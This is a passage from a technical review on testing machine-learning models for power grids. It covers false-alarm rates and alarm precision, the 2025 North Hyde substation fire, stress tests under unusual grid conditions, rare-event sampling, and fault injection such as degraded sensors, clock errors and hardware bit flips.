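If 7.6% of the messages were attacks, this gives an F1 of 0.141. Moore counted a group of messages as an attack if any message in it was one, so larger groups have a higher p and a higher F1. The whole column is what we would expect if all five detectors had flagged everything. Alarm counts would show whether they did, but the paper gives only F1 for the second laboratory.

The second dataset also lacked some of the inputs, including 8 of the 21 that the random forest and the LSTM used, and Moore filled the gaps with zeros. The zeros alone could make every message look abnormal. Moore expects that resetting the thresholds on local normal traffic would recover much of the lost performance, which is plausible but untested. A detector that always raises an alarm would have been easy to add to the comparison and would have exposed the problem immediately.

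Lozano-Paredes and colleagues had better results when they moved their autoencoders from the live substation to a laboratory one. With windows of a tenth of a second, the model that checks message numbering flagged all 59 attack windows. It also gave false alarms on 208 of about 255,000 normal windows, a rate of 0.08%, but only 22% of its alarms were correct. The model that checks timing did much worse. With half-second windows, it caught 5 of 7 message-suppression windows and gave 1,074 false alarms, so fewer than one in 200 of its alarms was correct. The researchers consider a false-positive rate below 5% of traffic acceptable because attacks are rare, but a larger share of alarms are false when attacks are rarer.

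### How many alarms are correct

Suppose a utility has 1,000 transformers, one of which has a serious defect. A detector finds 99% of defects and raises a false alarm on 1% of healthy transformers. On average it gives 0.99 correct alarms and 9.99 false ones, or about 11 in total, of which 9% are correct. In general, the share of correct alarms is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of transformers with a defect, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. If the tester had used a test set in which half the transformers were defective, the same detector would have had 99% correct alarms. A precision figure therefore means little unless the test has the same proportion of defects as the fleet, or the tester recalculates it with this formula.

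Whether 9% is good enough depends on what an inspection costs. Eleven inspections are worth paying for if they find a transformer that might otherwise catch fire. But if the detector runs every month and its false alarms fall on different transformers each time, crews would have to inspect about 120 healthy transformers a year. A utility that can make only 50 inspections would have to leave most alarms unchecked. It could instead rank the transformers by score and inspect the top 50, and the tester should then measure how many of those have real defects.

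A second, independent check greatly increases the share of alarms that are correct. If engineers follow each alarm with a laboratory test that confirms 90% of real defects and wrongly confirms 5% of false alarms, about 64% of the remaining alarms are correct. However, the combined detection rate falls from 99% to 89%. The improvement is smaller if both checks make the same mistakes, for instance because a harmless source of gas affects both the sensor and the laboratory sample.

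If ten out of eleven alarms are false, operators may begin to close them without looking. If they investigate only half the alarms, they will find fewer than half the defects, even with a detector that catches 99% of them. *Early Anomaly-Onset Detection based on Wigner–Ville Distribution Slice Spectra* (2026) mentions this alarm fatigue as a reason to accept a less sensitive detector, though its detector is for fast grid disturbances. A utility can measure the effect in a trial by adding known defects from old records to the alarm list and counting how many the operators investigate.

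### The North Hyde fire

At 23:21 on 20 March 2025, one of three large transformers at North Hyde, a 275-kilovolt substation in west London, tripped and caught fire. According to the *North Hyde Review Final Report* (2025) by NESO, Britain's system operator, relays isolated the transformer in about 110 milliseconds and a standby transformer took over without interrupting supply. Twenty-eight minutes later, damage from the fire tripped the neighbouring transformer. The standby transformer also lost its supply because it was by then on the same circuit. The outage affected 71,655 customers, and Heathrow Airport closed.

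Specialists hired by the owner, National Grid, traced the fire to a bushing, the insulated sleeve that carries a conductor through the wall of the tank. Moisture had most likely entered the bushing and caused a short circuit, but the fire destroyed too much evidence for them to be certain.

More than six years earlier, in July 2018, an oil sample from that bushing had shown moisture in the most serious of National Grid's categories. Under the company's guidance, such a reading indicated an imminent fault, and staff were supposed to replace the bushing and keep the transformer out of service until they had done so or taken other precautions. Someone entered the reading in the online system, but the company did not take the required action, and none of its later controls caught the omission. A new sampling procedure in 2020 made responsibilities clearer but did not require staff to review old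 readings.

Delays to maintenance also removed several chances to check the equipment again. National Grid postponed maintenance planned for October 2021 to prioritise riskier equipment. A problem with the neighbouring transformer prevented the work in October 2022, and a defect at another substation prevented it in September 2024. The company then moved the next date, in May 2025, to November. The planned maintenance did not include bushing samples, but NESO thought the company could have taken them during the outage.

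The other checks gave no reason for concern. Oil from the main tank looked normal. The transformer's end-of-life score was 12.7 out of 100, where 100 means due for replacement, but the score excluded bushings because they are replaceable parts. From December 2022, crews did radio and infrared surveys every three months to compensate for the late maintenance. These surveys could not detect the moisture, but they might have detected its effects. The last surveys, in December 2024, found nothing, and the next were due three days after the fire.

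A more accurate model would have made no difference in 2018, because the sample had already revealed the defect. In 2024 a model could have helped only if its inputs included the old bushing reading or data from a sensor on the bushing. A model trained on main-tank gases and end-of-life scores would probably have ranked this transformer among the healthy ones. A simple search for severe readings with no subsequent repair would have found it without machine learning.

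The regulator Ofgem (2025) called the cause a preventable technical fault, opened an enforcement investigation and announced an independent audit. In *DNV Independent Asset Audit*, Cliteur, Holmes and colleagues (2025) concluded that National Grid's practices were generally good. They found no missed interventions among the assets with the worst health indicators, which is some evidence that the lapse at North Hyde was unusual. But staff had taken only 72.8% of bushing samples on time, compared with 93.8% of main-tank samples. The auditors expected a lower figure for bushings because sampling them requires an outage.

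The audit also found that repair orders arising from an asset's condition had no due dates, so nobody could calculate how many of them staff completed on time. National Grid was not unusual in this. In March 2026 the regulator asked for target dates and clearer guidance on bushings. National Grid (2026) replied that it had already reworded the guidance and that a new system, due to go live that year, would improve tracking of target dates.

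Due dates would let a tester measure the response to an alarm separately from the alarm's accuracy. The tester could enter a marked test alarm into the maintenance system and measure how long it takes to become a repair order with a named owner and a deadline. For real alarms, the tester could measure the share that lead to a decision within the time the guidance allows and count the severe readings still open after that time.

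## Stress tests under unfamiliar grid conditions

A model can pass every test on familiar data and still fail when grid conditions change. Utilities build new lines, solar plants replace rotating generators, and a heatwave can push demand above any level on record. A stress test measures how a model performs when its input measurements are correct but the conditions are rare, extreme or unfamiliar. Broken or missing inputs need separate tests.

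### Building the test cases

The tester first writes down the intended operating range, meaning the conditions in which the utility plans to rely on the model. For a surrogate model that screens possible outages, it might look like this:

| Condition | Edge of the range | Beyond the range |
|---|---|---|
| Grid layout | Any one line out | Three lines out, or a newly built line |
| Demand | The record peak | 10% above the record |
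| Weather | The coldest day in ten years | A week of such days |
| Generator outages | Two large units out | Five out, from a shared gas shortage |
| Inverter-connected generation | 60% of output | 80% of output |

The tester measures the model's errors at the edge of the range and, for inputs beyond it, checks whether the surrounding software rejects them and switches to the fallback.

The share of inverters matters particularly for fault detectors. A rotating generator can briefly feed several times its rated current into a fault, but an inverter usually limits its current to slightly above its rated value. A detector trained on large fault currents may miss the smaller ones.

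Rare conditions often occur together. Severe cold raises demand and can also freeze gas equipment and put ice on wind turbines. With four levels for each of the five conditions, testing every combination would take 1,024 cases, but a standard experimental design covers every pair of levels in 16 cases and every set of three in 64. The tester can then add larger combinations that have a common cause, such as a winter storm. A conventional solver should also check that each case is physically possible. If the solver finds no solution, the tester has no correct answer to compare with the model's, though an operator would still want a warning.

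Stress test results need to be broken down by grid condition. In *LUMINA*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared eight neural network designs for optimal power flow and found that errors grew with demand. Errors also tended to be larger at busbars with more connections (correlation 0.51). They recommend reporting the 95th and 99th percentiles of limit violations for each operating regime, since an average can hide the worst cases.

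### Keeping whole periods out of training

Weather tests need a definition of "extreme". *Bayesian Transformer for Probabilistic Load Forecasting in Smart Grids* (2026) defines a cold snap as at least three consecutive days with minimum temperatures below the 5th percentile for the month. This rule and a similar one for heat label 6.2 to 9.8% of the test hours in its five datasets as extreme. Temperatures during Winter Storm Uri, which hit Texas in February 2021, were about 8 °C below the threshold. An average over all the extreme hours would mostly reflect much milder events, so the tester should report the most severe ones individually.

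*Interpretable Physics-Informed Load Forecasting for U.S. Grid Resilience* (2026) splits Texas demand records by date. The model trains on 2018 to 2022, and the test years, 2024 and 2025, include an Arctic outbreak, a heat dome and another cold snap. The split is sound, but the training data includes Winter Storm Uri, which struck in February 2021, so the test cannot show how the model would handle a storm of that severity without having trained on one. A tester could train a second version without that month and test it on that month. The recorded demand would still understate true demand in the worst hours, because operators were disconnecting customers.

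### Moving a detector to another relay

Testers can hold out locations in the same way. *Characterizing Cross-Relay Generalization Failure in Machine Learning-Based Power System Protection*, from October 2026, measured how well a fault detector trained at one relay works at another. The simulated 110-kilovolt grid has three busbars and four lines, with a relay at both ends of each line. The researchers trained a separate detector on the voltages and currents at each of the eight relays, then tested every detector at all eight. Of the 64 combinations, 56 tested a detector at a relay it wasn't trained on. They repeated the training with five random seeds.

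All the detectors used the same split, with 3,266 simulations for training, 700 for validation and 701 for testing. The researchers chose each detector's threshold at its own relay and kept it unchanged at the others, as a utility might if it copied a trained relay to a new site.

The model was a simple baseline, a small neural network that received raw, unscaled measurements. It detected faults anywhere in the power network but did not identify the faulted line. A purpose-built relay might transfer much better or worse.

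| | Own relay | Other relays | Worst pair, averaged over seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 score | 0.730 | 0.734 | 0.575 |
| Accuracy | 0.701 | 0.675 | 0.573 |
| AUC | 0.793 | 0.749 | 0.681 |
| False-positive rate | 0.088 | 0.341 | 0.908 |
| False-negative rate | 0.399 | 0.318 | 0.573 |

The false-positive rate almost quadrupled, but the F1 score hardly moved because the detectors also missed fewer faults. F1 was also a poor measure here because about 68% of the windows contained a fault, so a detector that always signalled a fault would have scored 0.81, higher than the trained detectors scored even at their own relays. Real lines are almost always free of faults, so false positives would matter far more in service. The detectors made 200 decisions a second, so a false-positive rate of 8.8% means about 18 false signals in each second without a fault, which made them unusable as relays even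 before the move.

The increase in false positives depended on where the detector came from. Detectors from the middle busbar had a false-positive rate of 0.670 at the two end busbars, while detectors from the end busbars had a rate of 0.360 at the middle one. The rate was only 0.096 for transfers between relays at the same busbar and 0.132 for transfers between the two end busbars. These last two groups make up 24 of the 56 transfers, so a tester who tried only one transfer could easily have concluded that the detector transfers well. The study covers only one simulated grid, and the effects may differ in size on others.

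### Surrogate models near a safety limit

A surrogate model can also fail on a familiar grid if the software that uses it concentrates on the conditions where the model is weakest. Sandia National Laboratories in the US spent three years on learned surrogates for contingency analysis, which calculates what each possible outage would do to the grid. Its *Resilience Enhancements through Deep Learning Yields* (2022) says their reliability in such high-consequence uses is unclear. It warns that optimisation software can exploit a model's prediction errors, and concludes that someone has to verify the worst case.

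In the Sandia and Georgia Tech paper *Optimization with Neural Network Feasibility Surrogates* (2023), Kilwein, Jalving and colleagues trained a neural network to classify generator settings as secure or insecure after a list of outages. They then added the network to the optimal power flow as a constraint, so that the optimiser looked for the cheapest settings that the network classified as secure. The cheapest settings usually lie at a limit. If the network wrongly classifies some cheap, insecure settings as secure, the optimiser will tend to choose them.

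In a two-dimensional example, a classifier trained on 50 evenly spread points correctly classified 97.7% of test points across the whole region, but only 60.5% of those very close to the security boundary, where guessing would have got about half right. Training on just ten points near the boundary raised accuracy there to 88.4%.

On standard test grids, where the test points were also concentrated near the boundary, accuracy was 89% for 118 busbars and six outages, 85% for 118 busbars and 33 outages, and 81% for 300 busbars and ten outages. The optimiser ran roughly 5 to 35 times faster with the network than with the full calculation. A tester most needs to know how many of the optimiser's settings would have broken a limit after an outage. Kilwein and colleagues did not report this, though they did report how far the settings differed from the full solution.

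Sandia's results support using such a surrogate to select cases for a full calculation, provided the tester has measured how many dangerous cases it misses near the boundary, but high average accuracy is not enough to justify letting an optimiser rely on it. Kilwein and colleagues warn that errors may be much larger outside the training range. *Physics-informed machine learning with optimization-based guarantees*, a later Sandia paper by Jalving, Eydenberg and colleagues, verified worst-case errors on grids of 14 and 118 busbars. Verifying a worst-case error requires proof over a whole input range.

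### Grids the model has never seen

Before testing a model on a new grid, a tester can describe the existing grid differently and check whether the model's answer changes. Renumbering the busbars in a data file, for example, has no physical effect. This test is easy to run because it does not require the correct answer. *Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence* (Peng and Nair, 2026) defined 13 such changes and tried them on 17 model configurations. Two were released, trained models, and the rest had random weights, to test the designs themselves. Every configuration failed at least six of the 13 checks. The tolerance was very tight, so some of the differences may be harmless, but with a tolerance 1,000 times looser, every configuration still failed at least four. Peng and Nair traced part of the problem in one released model to an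 indexing bug.

A new grid layout is a harder test. Some neural networks accept the layout as an input, but *Gradient-Free Topology Adaptation for Power Flow Surrogates via In-Context Whitening* (2026) argues that this is not enough, because the network learned how to use that input from only the layouts in its training data.

In *Toward Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Neural AC Power Flow*, Sanghi, Bhagavathula and colleagues (2026) trained three neural networks on grids of 30, 57 and 118 busbars and tested them on one with 500. They measured the mismatch between the predicted power entering and leaving each busbar. Randomly varying the electrical properties of lines during training reduced this mismatch by up to 54.6%. Training on all three small grids worked about as well as training on the best one alone, but neither matched training on the 500-busbar grid. Adding random outages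 helped one network but sometimes made the other two worse, possibly because some of the resulting cases were physically impossible.

Li and colleagues had more success by penalising limit violations during training. This cut violations by about 93% for one network trained on the 30- and 57-busbar grids and tested on the 118-busbar grid. They also found that a network trained on other grids needed 84% fewer training steps to adapt to a 500-busbar grid than one trained from scratch. Some training on the utility's own grid therefore still looks necessary, and the tester then has to evaluate the adapted model as a new one.

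### Random sampling, importance sampling and worst-case search

Corso, Moss and colleagues, in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, distinguish three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures happen. Random sampling suits the third but is slow when failures are rare.

Suppose a surrogate model fails only when extreme heat (1% of hours) coincides with the loss of a particular line (one hour in 1,000). If the two are independent, both occur in one hour out of 100,000. If the model misses an overload in half of those hours, its failure rate is 5 per million hours. Estimating this rate to within about 8% by random sampling takes about 29 million simulated hours.

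Importance sampling simulates the dangerous conditions more often and then corrects for having done so. The estimate is

(1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

where f is 1 if the model fails on case xᵢ and 0 otherwise, p is the real probability of the case, and q is its probability in the test. If the tester raises both conditions to 50%, they coincide in about 250 of 1,000 cases, and the model fails in about 125. Each failure has a weight of 0.00001 / 0.25, or 0.00004, so the estimate is 125 × 0.00004 / 1,000, which is again 5 in a million. The precision is the same as with 29 million random hours.

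The result is only as accurate as the assumed probabilities. If heat makes the line ten times as likely to be out, the true failure rate is ten times the estimate. The sample also contains only about 250 ordinary hours, each with a weight of nearly 4, so one failure among them would raise the estimate to about 4 in 1,000. Even if none of them fail, the failure rate in ordinary hours could still be as high as 1.2% by the rule of three, so the tester needs a separate test for ordinary hours.

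Owen, Maximov and Chertkov (2017), in *Importance sampling the union of rare events*, identify two common problems with rare-event sampling. Some samples may get extreme weights, or the sampling may never reach a failure, which makes the estimate far too low. Their method avoids both by choosing one possible failure at random and then drawing a grid state in which it happens. With 10,000 samples, it estimated probabilities below 10⁻²² with a relative error of about 0.24%. These estimates assume a simplified linear grid model and normally distributed fluctuations. On a real grid, something outside the model would almost certainly cause a failure before events this rare did.

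The gain from importance sampling can be much smaller in a realistic study. Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids*, used a fast surrogate of a 240-busbar grid to estimate how often a brief single-phase fault leads to overloads. For any overload, which had a probability of 5.6%, importance sampling took 1.2 hours and random sampling took 6.1. For the rarest event, with a probability of about 0.3%, they took 7.9 and 15.4 hours, so the speedup fell from about fivefold to twofold. These ratios are rough because the runs were not designed to reach equal precision.

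The two methods gave similar probabilities, but both used the same surrogate, and more samples would not correct an error in it. For 25 lines left out of the fitting, the surrogate's voltage angles and frequencies differed from those in a detailed simulation by about 10% on average. Almada and colleagues did not check the overload probabilities against that simulation. Inverters supplied about 20% of generation in the grid model, so the results do not show what happens at higher shares.

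A worst-case search looks for the largest error, however unlikely the conditions. *Generating adversarial inputs for a graph neural network model* (2026) reports such a search on a learned power-flow model of a 14-busbar grid. It found voltage errors of up to 0.08 pu, enough for the model to show a normal 1.00 pu at a busbar that is really at 1.08 pu. In another search, changing the voltage at one busbar by 0.04 pu from a training example could be enough to produce an error that met the search's criteria. *Probabilistic Assessment of Rare Transient Instability Events via Kriging-based Active Learning Framework* (2026) describes a search that picks each new simulation to approach the boundary of instability, and that can start with only stable cases.

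A search can find a failure but can't estimate how often it will happen, so testers need both a search and a sampling method. Even if the search finds nothing, it may have missed a failure.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

In service, software can compare each input with the lowest and highest values in the tests. This simple check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values. A common remedy is the Mahalanobis distance d, defined by

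d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where x is the input, μ the average of the training data, and Σ a matrix describing how the inputs vary together. Suppose summer temperature and demand have a correlation of 0.9. An afternoon with both two standard deviations above average has a distance of 2.1. If the temperature is equally high but demand is two standard deviations below average, the distance is 8.9. That combination might mean that an outage has already disconnected many customers.

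An unfamiliar input does not necessarily cause an error. The cross-relay study measured the distance between each network's internal representations of data from its own relay and from the other relays. For windows without a fault, the correlation between this distance and the false-positive rate was −0.38, so false positives tended to be more common where the distance was smaller. For fault windows, the correlation with the false-negative rate was 0.35. Rank correlations were weaker, at −0.19 and 0.04. These figures are weak evidence because they come from one random seed and many of the 56 pairs share a detector or a test relay. The negative correlation may arise because a network that flags nearly everything represents all the windows it flags similarly, but the researchers did not test this.

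Distance from the training data can mislead because a detector's errors depend on which side of its decision boundary an input falls. If the boundary is a current of 2 pu, a fault at 10 pu may be far from anything in the training data and still be easy to classify. A harmless current of 2.1 pu may be close to the training data and cause a false trip. A distance check could also easily accept the 0.04 pu voltage change in the worst-case search.

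The output of a power-flow surrogate, unlike that of a fault detector, can be checked directly against the power-balance equations. Software can put the output into the equations and calculate the mismatch at every busbar, which is much faster than solving them. A large mismatch means the output is wrong, even if the input resembles the training data. The software must also check line ratings, because an output can satisfy the equations and still show an overloaded line.

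Li and colleagues list the best way to recognise extrapolation as an open question. The input check therefore needs testing too, by running it on the stress cases and comparing the model's error rates on accepted and rejected inputs. If the check rejects 10% of the cases and those contain only 10% of the errors, it is no better than rejecting inputs at random.

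## Injecting faults into measurements, communications and computing hardware

Stress tests give a model correct measurements of an unusual grid, but in service the measurements can be wrong even when the grid is operating normally. A wire works loose, a clock drifts, a network switch drops messages, or a memory cell changes from 0 to 1. Such errors are too rare to wait for, so testers introduce them on purpose. Engineers call this fault injection, and the IEC lists it, as fault insertion testing, among its techniques for validating safety systems. An injected fault is an error in data, communications, software or hardware, not a short circuit, though many of the tests also need a short circuit.

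### Running a clean copy and a faulty copy

The tester first chooses what to break and where, when the error starts, how long it lasts and how severe it is. For example, the phase A current reading at one end of a line might stick at its last magnitude for one second, starting 50 milliseconds before a short circuit. The tester then runs two identical copies of the detector on the same recording, one with the error and one without, and compares their decisions. Without the clean copy, the tester can't separate the mistakes the error caused from those the detector would have made anyway.

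A stuck current reading would look correct on a line where the true current hardly changes. The tester therefore repeats each injection with an electrical fault, to find missed trips, and without one, to find false trips.

Each run falls into one of five classes. It is harmless if the faulty copy makes the same decision as the clean one by the deadline. It is detected if a check rejects the data or the output before the deadline, so that a fallback can take over. It is late if the right decision or the alarm comes after the deadline. It is silently wrong if the decision is wrong and nothing raises an alarm, and crashed if the program stops. For a model that outputs a number, such as a voltage, the tester must also decide in advance how large a difference counts as harmless.

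The time limit for counting a run as hung needs to suit the device. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang et al., 2026), which studied graphics processors, set the limit at twice the duration of the fault-free run, but a relay can miss its deadline with a much smaller delay.

Detection coverage is the share of harmful injections that the checks catch in time:

C = detected runs / (all runs − harmless runs)

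IEC 61508 has a similar measure, diagnostic coverage, which a glossary from the equipment maker Schneider Electric defines as the fraction of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. Like a safety integrity level, this measure often leaves out false trips, so a relay tester should also count injections that cause them as harmful.

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 injections into a learned relay and gets these results:

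| Injected fault | Runs | Harmless | Detected | Late | Silently wrong | Crashed | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One phase missing | 200 | 20 | 171 | 3 | 6 | 0 | 95% |
| Current reading frozen | 200 | 60 | 70 | 10 | 60 | 0 | 50% |
| Messages delayed | 200 | 150 | 30 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| One bit of a weight flipped | 400 | 372 | 4 | 0 | 16 | 8 | 14% |
| Total | 1,000 | 602 | 275 | 33 | 82 | 8 | 69% |

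Counting the harmless runs as successes would raise the total from 69% to 88%, although the checks did not make those runs harmless. The eight crashes count as undetected because this relay has no watchdog, a timer that raises an alarm when a program stops responding. If a watchdog caught all eight in time, coverage of bit flips would rise to 43%.

Total coverage also depends on how many errors of each type the tester injected. If frozen readings were ten times as common in service as each of the other three errors, coverage in service would be about 55%. The separate rows are therefore more useful than the total.

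### Sensors, clocks, messages and layout data

A blown fuse or loose wire can cut off the measurement of one phase, and the software may record a zero. Zero is also a possible current, so the model needs a separate signal that the reading is missing. A frozen reading is harder to detect because its value is plausible, but real measurements always fluctuate slightly, so a reading whose last digits have not changed for several seconds is suspicious.

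Large short circuits can distort the current measurement. A current transformer uses an iron core to supply the relay with a small copy of the line current. If the short-circuit current saturates the core, the core cannot hold any more magnetic flux. The copy then collapses for part of each cycle, so the relay receives too little current during a severe fault.

Clock errors matter most when software compares measurements from different places, as a line differential relay does. If the clock at one end of the line is wrong by Δt seconds, a healthy line appears to lose a current of

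2 I sin(π f Δt)

where I is the load current and f the grid frequency. On a 50-hertz line carrying 1,000 amperes, an error of one millisecond produces an apparent loss of 313 amperes, which could look like a fault inside the line.

*A Survey on Failure Analysis and Fault Injection in AI Systems* (2024) lists lost packets and slow traffic among the network errors that testers inject. Their effect depends on how the software around the model handles a delayed message. The decision may be late if the software waits for the message, or on time but wrong if it reuses the previous one.

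Grid-layout data can be wrong even when all the measurements are correct. Suppose the data show three identical parallel lines in service, but a breaker has disconnected one of them. A surrogate model using these data would calculate a third of the total flow for each line, while the two remaining lines each carry half. A power-balance check would accept this result if it used the same wrong layout. Comparing the result with the measured currents would expose the error.

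Deliberately falsified measurements need separate tests. Random errors usually make readings disagree with each other, but an attacker may change several readings so that they still agree, and may do so at the worst moment. Good results with random errors are therefore only weak evidence that a system can resist an attack. Security specialists normally run these tests on an isolated copy of the system, mainly to find out whether some independent measurement would reveal the change.

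### Two studies of degraded measurements

*Robustness Evaluation of Machine Learning Models for Fault Classification and Localization* (Oelhaf, Pashaei and colleagues, December 2025) tested small neural networks on the simulated short circuits of PROTECT-90 with measurements removed or degraded. The networks identified the type of electrical fault and estimated its location from 50 milliseconds of data. With complete data, the F1 score for fault type was 0.990 and the average location error was 7.8% of the line's length.

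Losing one phase cut the F1 score to between 0.85 and 0.87, a fall of about 13%, and raised the location error to about 9.8%. Losing all the current measurements raised the location error to 20.6%, an increase of 163%. On a 50-kilometre line, a repair crew would on average start about 10 kilometres from the fault instead of 4. Losing all the voltage measurements raised the error to 13.4%. Gaps of up to 20 milliseconds made little difference, perhaps because at least 30 milliseconds of data remained in each window.

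Losing all the currents or all the voltages changed the F1 score by less than 0.06%. The researchers think the network relies on comparing the phases, which it can still do with only the three voltages or the three currents. The result also suggests that they retrained the network for each scenario, which they did not state clearly. A network trained on both kinds of measurement would probably do worse if all the currents suddenly became zero.

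Retraining the network shows how much useful information the remaining sensors provide, which helps a utility decide where to install sensors, while testing the original network shows what happens in the seconds after a sensor fails. A study that followed the seven reporting dimensions would state which procedure it used.

In their August 2026 framework, Oelhaf and colleagues trained models on clean data and degraded only the test data, repeating each random disturbance five times. They added noise, shifted the timing of each relay's samples, and cut off the peaks of the currents to imitate saturation. All the results are for 20-millisecond windows.

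| Test data | Fault type F1, neural network | Fault type F1, boosted trees | Location error, neural network | Location error, boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.991 | 0.745 | 10.2% | 14.8% |
| Moderate noise (20 dB) | 0.989 | 0.592 | 10.5% | 14.9% |
| Severe noise (10 dB) | 0.982 | 0.274 | 12.6% | 15.8% |
| Currents cut off at 50% of peak | 0.982 | 0.682 | 15.9% | 17.4% |
| Currents cut off at 30% of peak | 0.959 | 0.534 | 24.4% | 20.6% |
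| Timing shifts, 4 samples (0.6 ms) | 0.983 | 0.682 | 15.1% | 15.3% |

At 10 decibels, the noise is about a third as large as the signal, far worse than a healthy instrument would produce. This noise cut the trees' F1 score from 0.74 to 0.27, while the neural network stayed above 0.95 in every test. This is weak evidence against decision trees in general, because the trees do much better on clean data when given longer windows, and the noise test did not include longer windows.

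The saturation results are also only a rough guide, because real saturation usually begins some milliseconds into a fault and may affect one half of the cycle more than the other. The researchers describe their method as a deliberately simple substitute and leave a realistic transformer model to future work. They also did not apply the disturbances to conventional fault locators, so the table cannot show whether learned methods are more fragile than conventional ones.

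### Robustness and clean accuracy

The neural network located faults more accurately than the trees on clean data, but less accurately when severe clipping removed most of the currents' peaks. The network would still have the lower average error if such clipping affected less than about 55% of faults and the rest gave clean data. However, saturation is most likely in the largest short circuits, where a wrong location may matter more than the average error reflects.

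The drop in a model's score between clean and degraded data can also be misleading. A model that always gives the same answer is useless, yet its score does not drop when its inputs get worse. The tester should therefore set limits on both the errors made with degraded data and the drop in score.

### What one flipped bit can do

Computing hardware can corrupt a calculation even when the measurements are correct. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays can flip a stored bit, as can alpha particles from traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging. Neither damages the chip, and the error disappears when software next writes to that memory cell.

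The effect depends on which bit flips. A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, eight exponent bits that form a whole number E, and 23 fraction bits that form a whole number F. Its value is normally

(−1)ˢ × 2ᴱ⁻¹²⁷ × (1 + F / 2²³)

For 0.5, the fraction field F is zero and the exponent field E is 126, or 01111110 in binary. Flipping the top exponent bit changes E to 11111110, or 254, and the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping the top fraction bit instead gives 0.75, and flipping the lowest fraction bit changes the value by only about 0.00000006.

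The effect of a bit flip also depends on the original value. In the number 2, the top exponent bit is already 1, so flipping it gives zero. *TreeFI* (2026) uses this dependence to reduce testing by grouping a network's values into ranges that respond similarly to a bit flip. It needed up to 72 times fewer injections than an earlier sampling method.

Suppose the corrupted weight of 1.7 × 10³⁸ multiplies an input of 3. The product is too large for the format and becomes infinity. If a later step subtracts one infinity from another, the result is a special value called "not a number". Under the usual floating-point rules, checking whether this value exceeds the operating threshold always returns false. The relay would then never trip, and the error would go unnoticed until a short circuit occurred.

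Software can easily catch a bit flip that makes a weight extremely large by checking that every weight lies within its normal range. The same check would probably miss a change from 0.5 to 0.75. A checksum, a short number calculated from all the stored weights, would detect either change but not an error in the processor's arithmetic. Small devices often store weights as 8-bit whole numbers, where one flip can shift a value by at most half the range. This prevents extremely large values but makes a range check less useful.

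In experiments cited in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026), flipping a single top bit in a network's weights could make its output nearly random. However, when research covered by the 2024 survey exposed Google's TPU, a processor for neural networks, to neutrons, most of the resulting errors did not change the network's classification.

### A neural network in a proton beam

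In *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026) put a small computer board in a proton beam while it ran a neural network that classified pictures. The network processed the same ten pictures repeatedly, in random order and in blocks of 100, so the researchers knew every correct answer.

The beam test produced seven interruptions. Two ended with a restart of the program, four with a reboot or reset, and one after the researchers switched off the beam and cycled the power. On two other occasions, the network gave wrong answers without stopping. In the longer of these, it classified 61 pictures correctly and then labelled the next 39 as birds, although none of the ten test pictures showed a bird.

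Only the comparison with the known answers revealed that the network's answers were wrong. They kept arriving every 23 or 24 milliseconds, the program was still running, the system log contained no related error, and the power readings looked normal. A memory test had passed just before the block, but it covered only 0.5% of the memory. The run of wrong answers ended after about 0.9 seconds because the researchers had scheduled a reload of the network. The reload may not have fixed the underlying error, since the next block failed to finish.

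There may have been more silent errors, because records of the individual classes survive for only 62 of the 92 blocks. All nine events began under a wide beam that also reached the memory chip beside the processor. The researchers had used a narrow beam first, so they could not separate the effect of beam width from that of accumulated radiation.

An earlier neutron test that Memon and colleagues cite also checked the numbers behind each classification. Of 5,985 runs, 89 crashed, 46 gave a wrong class, and 2,886 gave different numbers but the same class. Those different numbers would be harmless in a detector that only names a fault type, but some might be harmful in a surrogate model that calculates voltages.

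### How far the beam results apply to substations

The proton test shows how a neural network's hardware can fail, but not how often it would fail in a substation. The beam was far more intense than natural radiation, the board's main memory had no error correction, and the researchers tested only one board.

Field records from conventional relays give a better idea of how often bit flips cause unwanted trips. In *Single Event Upsets in SEL Relays*, Haas and Zimmerman (2018) gave their company's design target as 500 years between bit flips in each relay. The company's field data for 2012 to 2016 showed fewer than one unwanted trip from a bit flip per 50,000 relay-years of service. In one such case, a line differential relay disconnected a line that had no fault.

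Fifty thousand years is about 440 million hours, so at that rate bit flips would use less than 1% of an allowance of one false trip per million hours. However, the figure comes from the manufacturer and can include only the trips that someone traced to a bit flip. A relay with a large neural network would also need more memory, so more bits could flip.

Chinese relays had incidents of this kind in 2018 and 2020. *Relay Protection Device Reliability Assessment* (2025) describes injection tests on a platform running real relay software. In 504 tests on the processor core that handles time-critical logic, the program halted 295 times. A halted relay cannot trip, but a watchdog can detect the halt.

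The same researchers tried error-correcting memory in a simpler test program. This memory repairs one wrong bit in a 64-bit group and detects two, but they injected only errors of two bits or more. The correction did little to reduce the total number of failures, and it seems to have replaced many halts with wrong results, which are harder to notice. Multi-bit errors should be very rare. The researchers estimate that 100,000 processor boards with a million bits of memory each would have about 270 upsets a year from their packaging. About 0.011% of these would affect more than one bit, or one multi-bit error in about 34 years across all the boards.

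The 39 birds are most relevant to grids as an example of a plausible output that no longer responds to its input. A fault detector could get stuck on "no fault" in the same way. If a line has an electrical fault every two years and the detector stays stuck for a month, the chance of a missed trip is about 4%.

Software could feed a recorded short circuit to the neural network every minute, with the trip output blocked, and check its answer. If the check worked, an output could stay stuck for at most about a minute, and the chance of an electrical fault in that time is about one in a million. Memon and colleagues suggested such known-answer checks but did not test them.

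### Unrealistic errors and shared causes

Many injection tools flip one random bit at a time. Tung and colleagues used a detailed simulation of a data-centre graphics processor to study how real defects might affect its output. Making individual points in the circuit stick at 0 or 1 produced about 25,000 cases of silently wrong results, containing some 600 million wrong values. About half of these values had become zero, and only 1% were infinity or "not a number". Of the rest, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit. The top bits flipped least often, so the top-bit flip that turns 0.5 into 1.7 × 10³⁸ is an extreme case.

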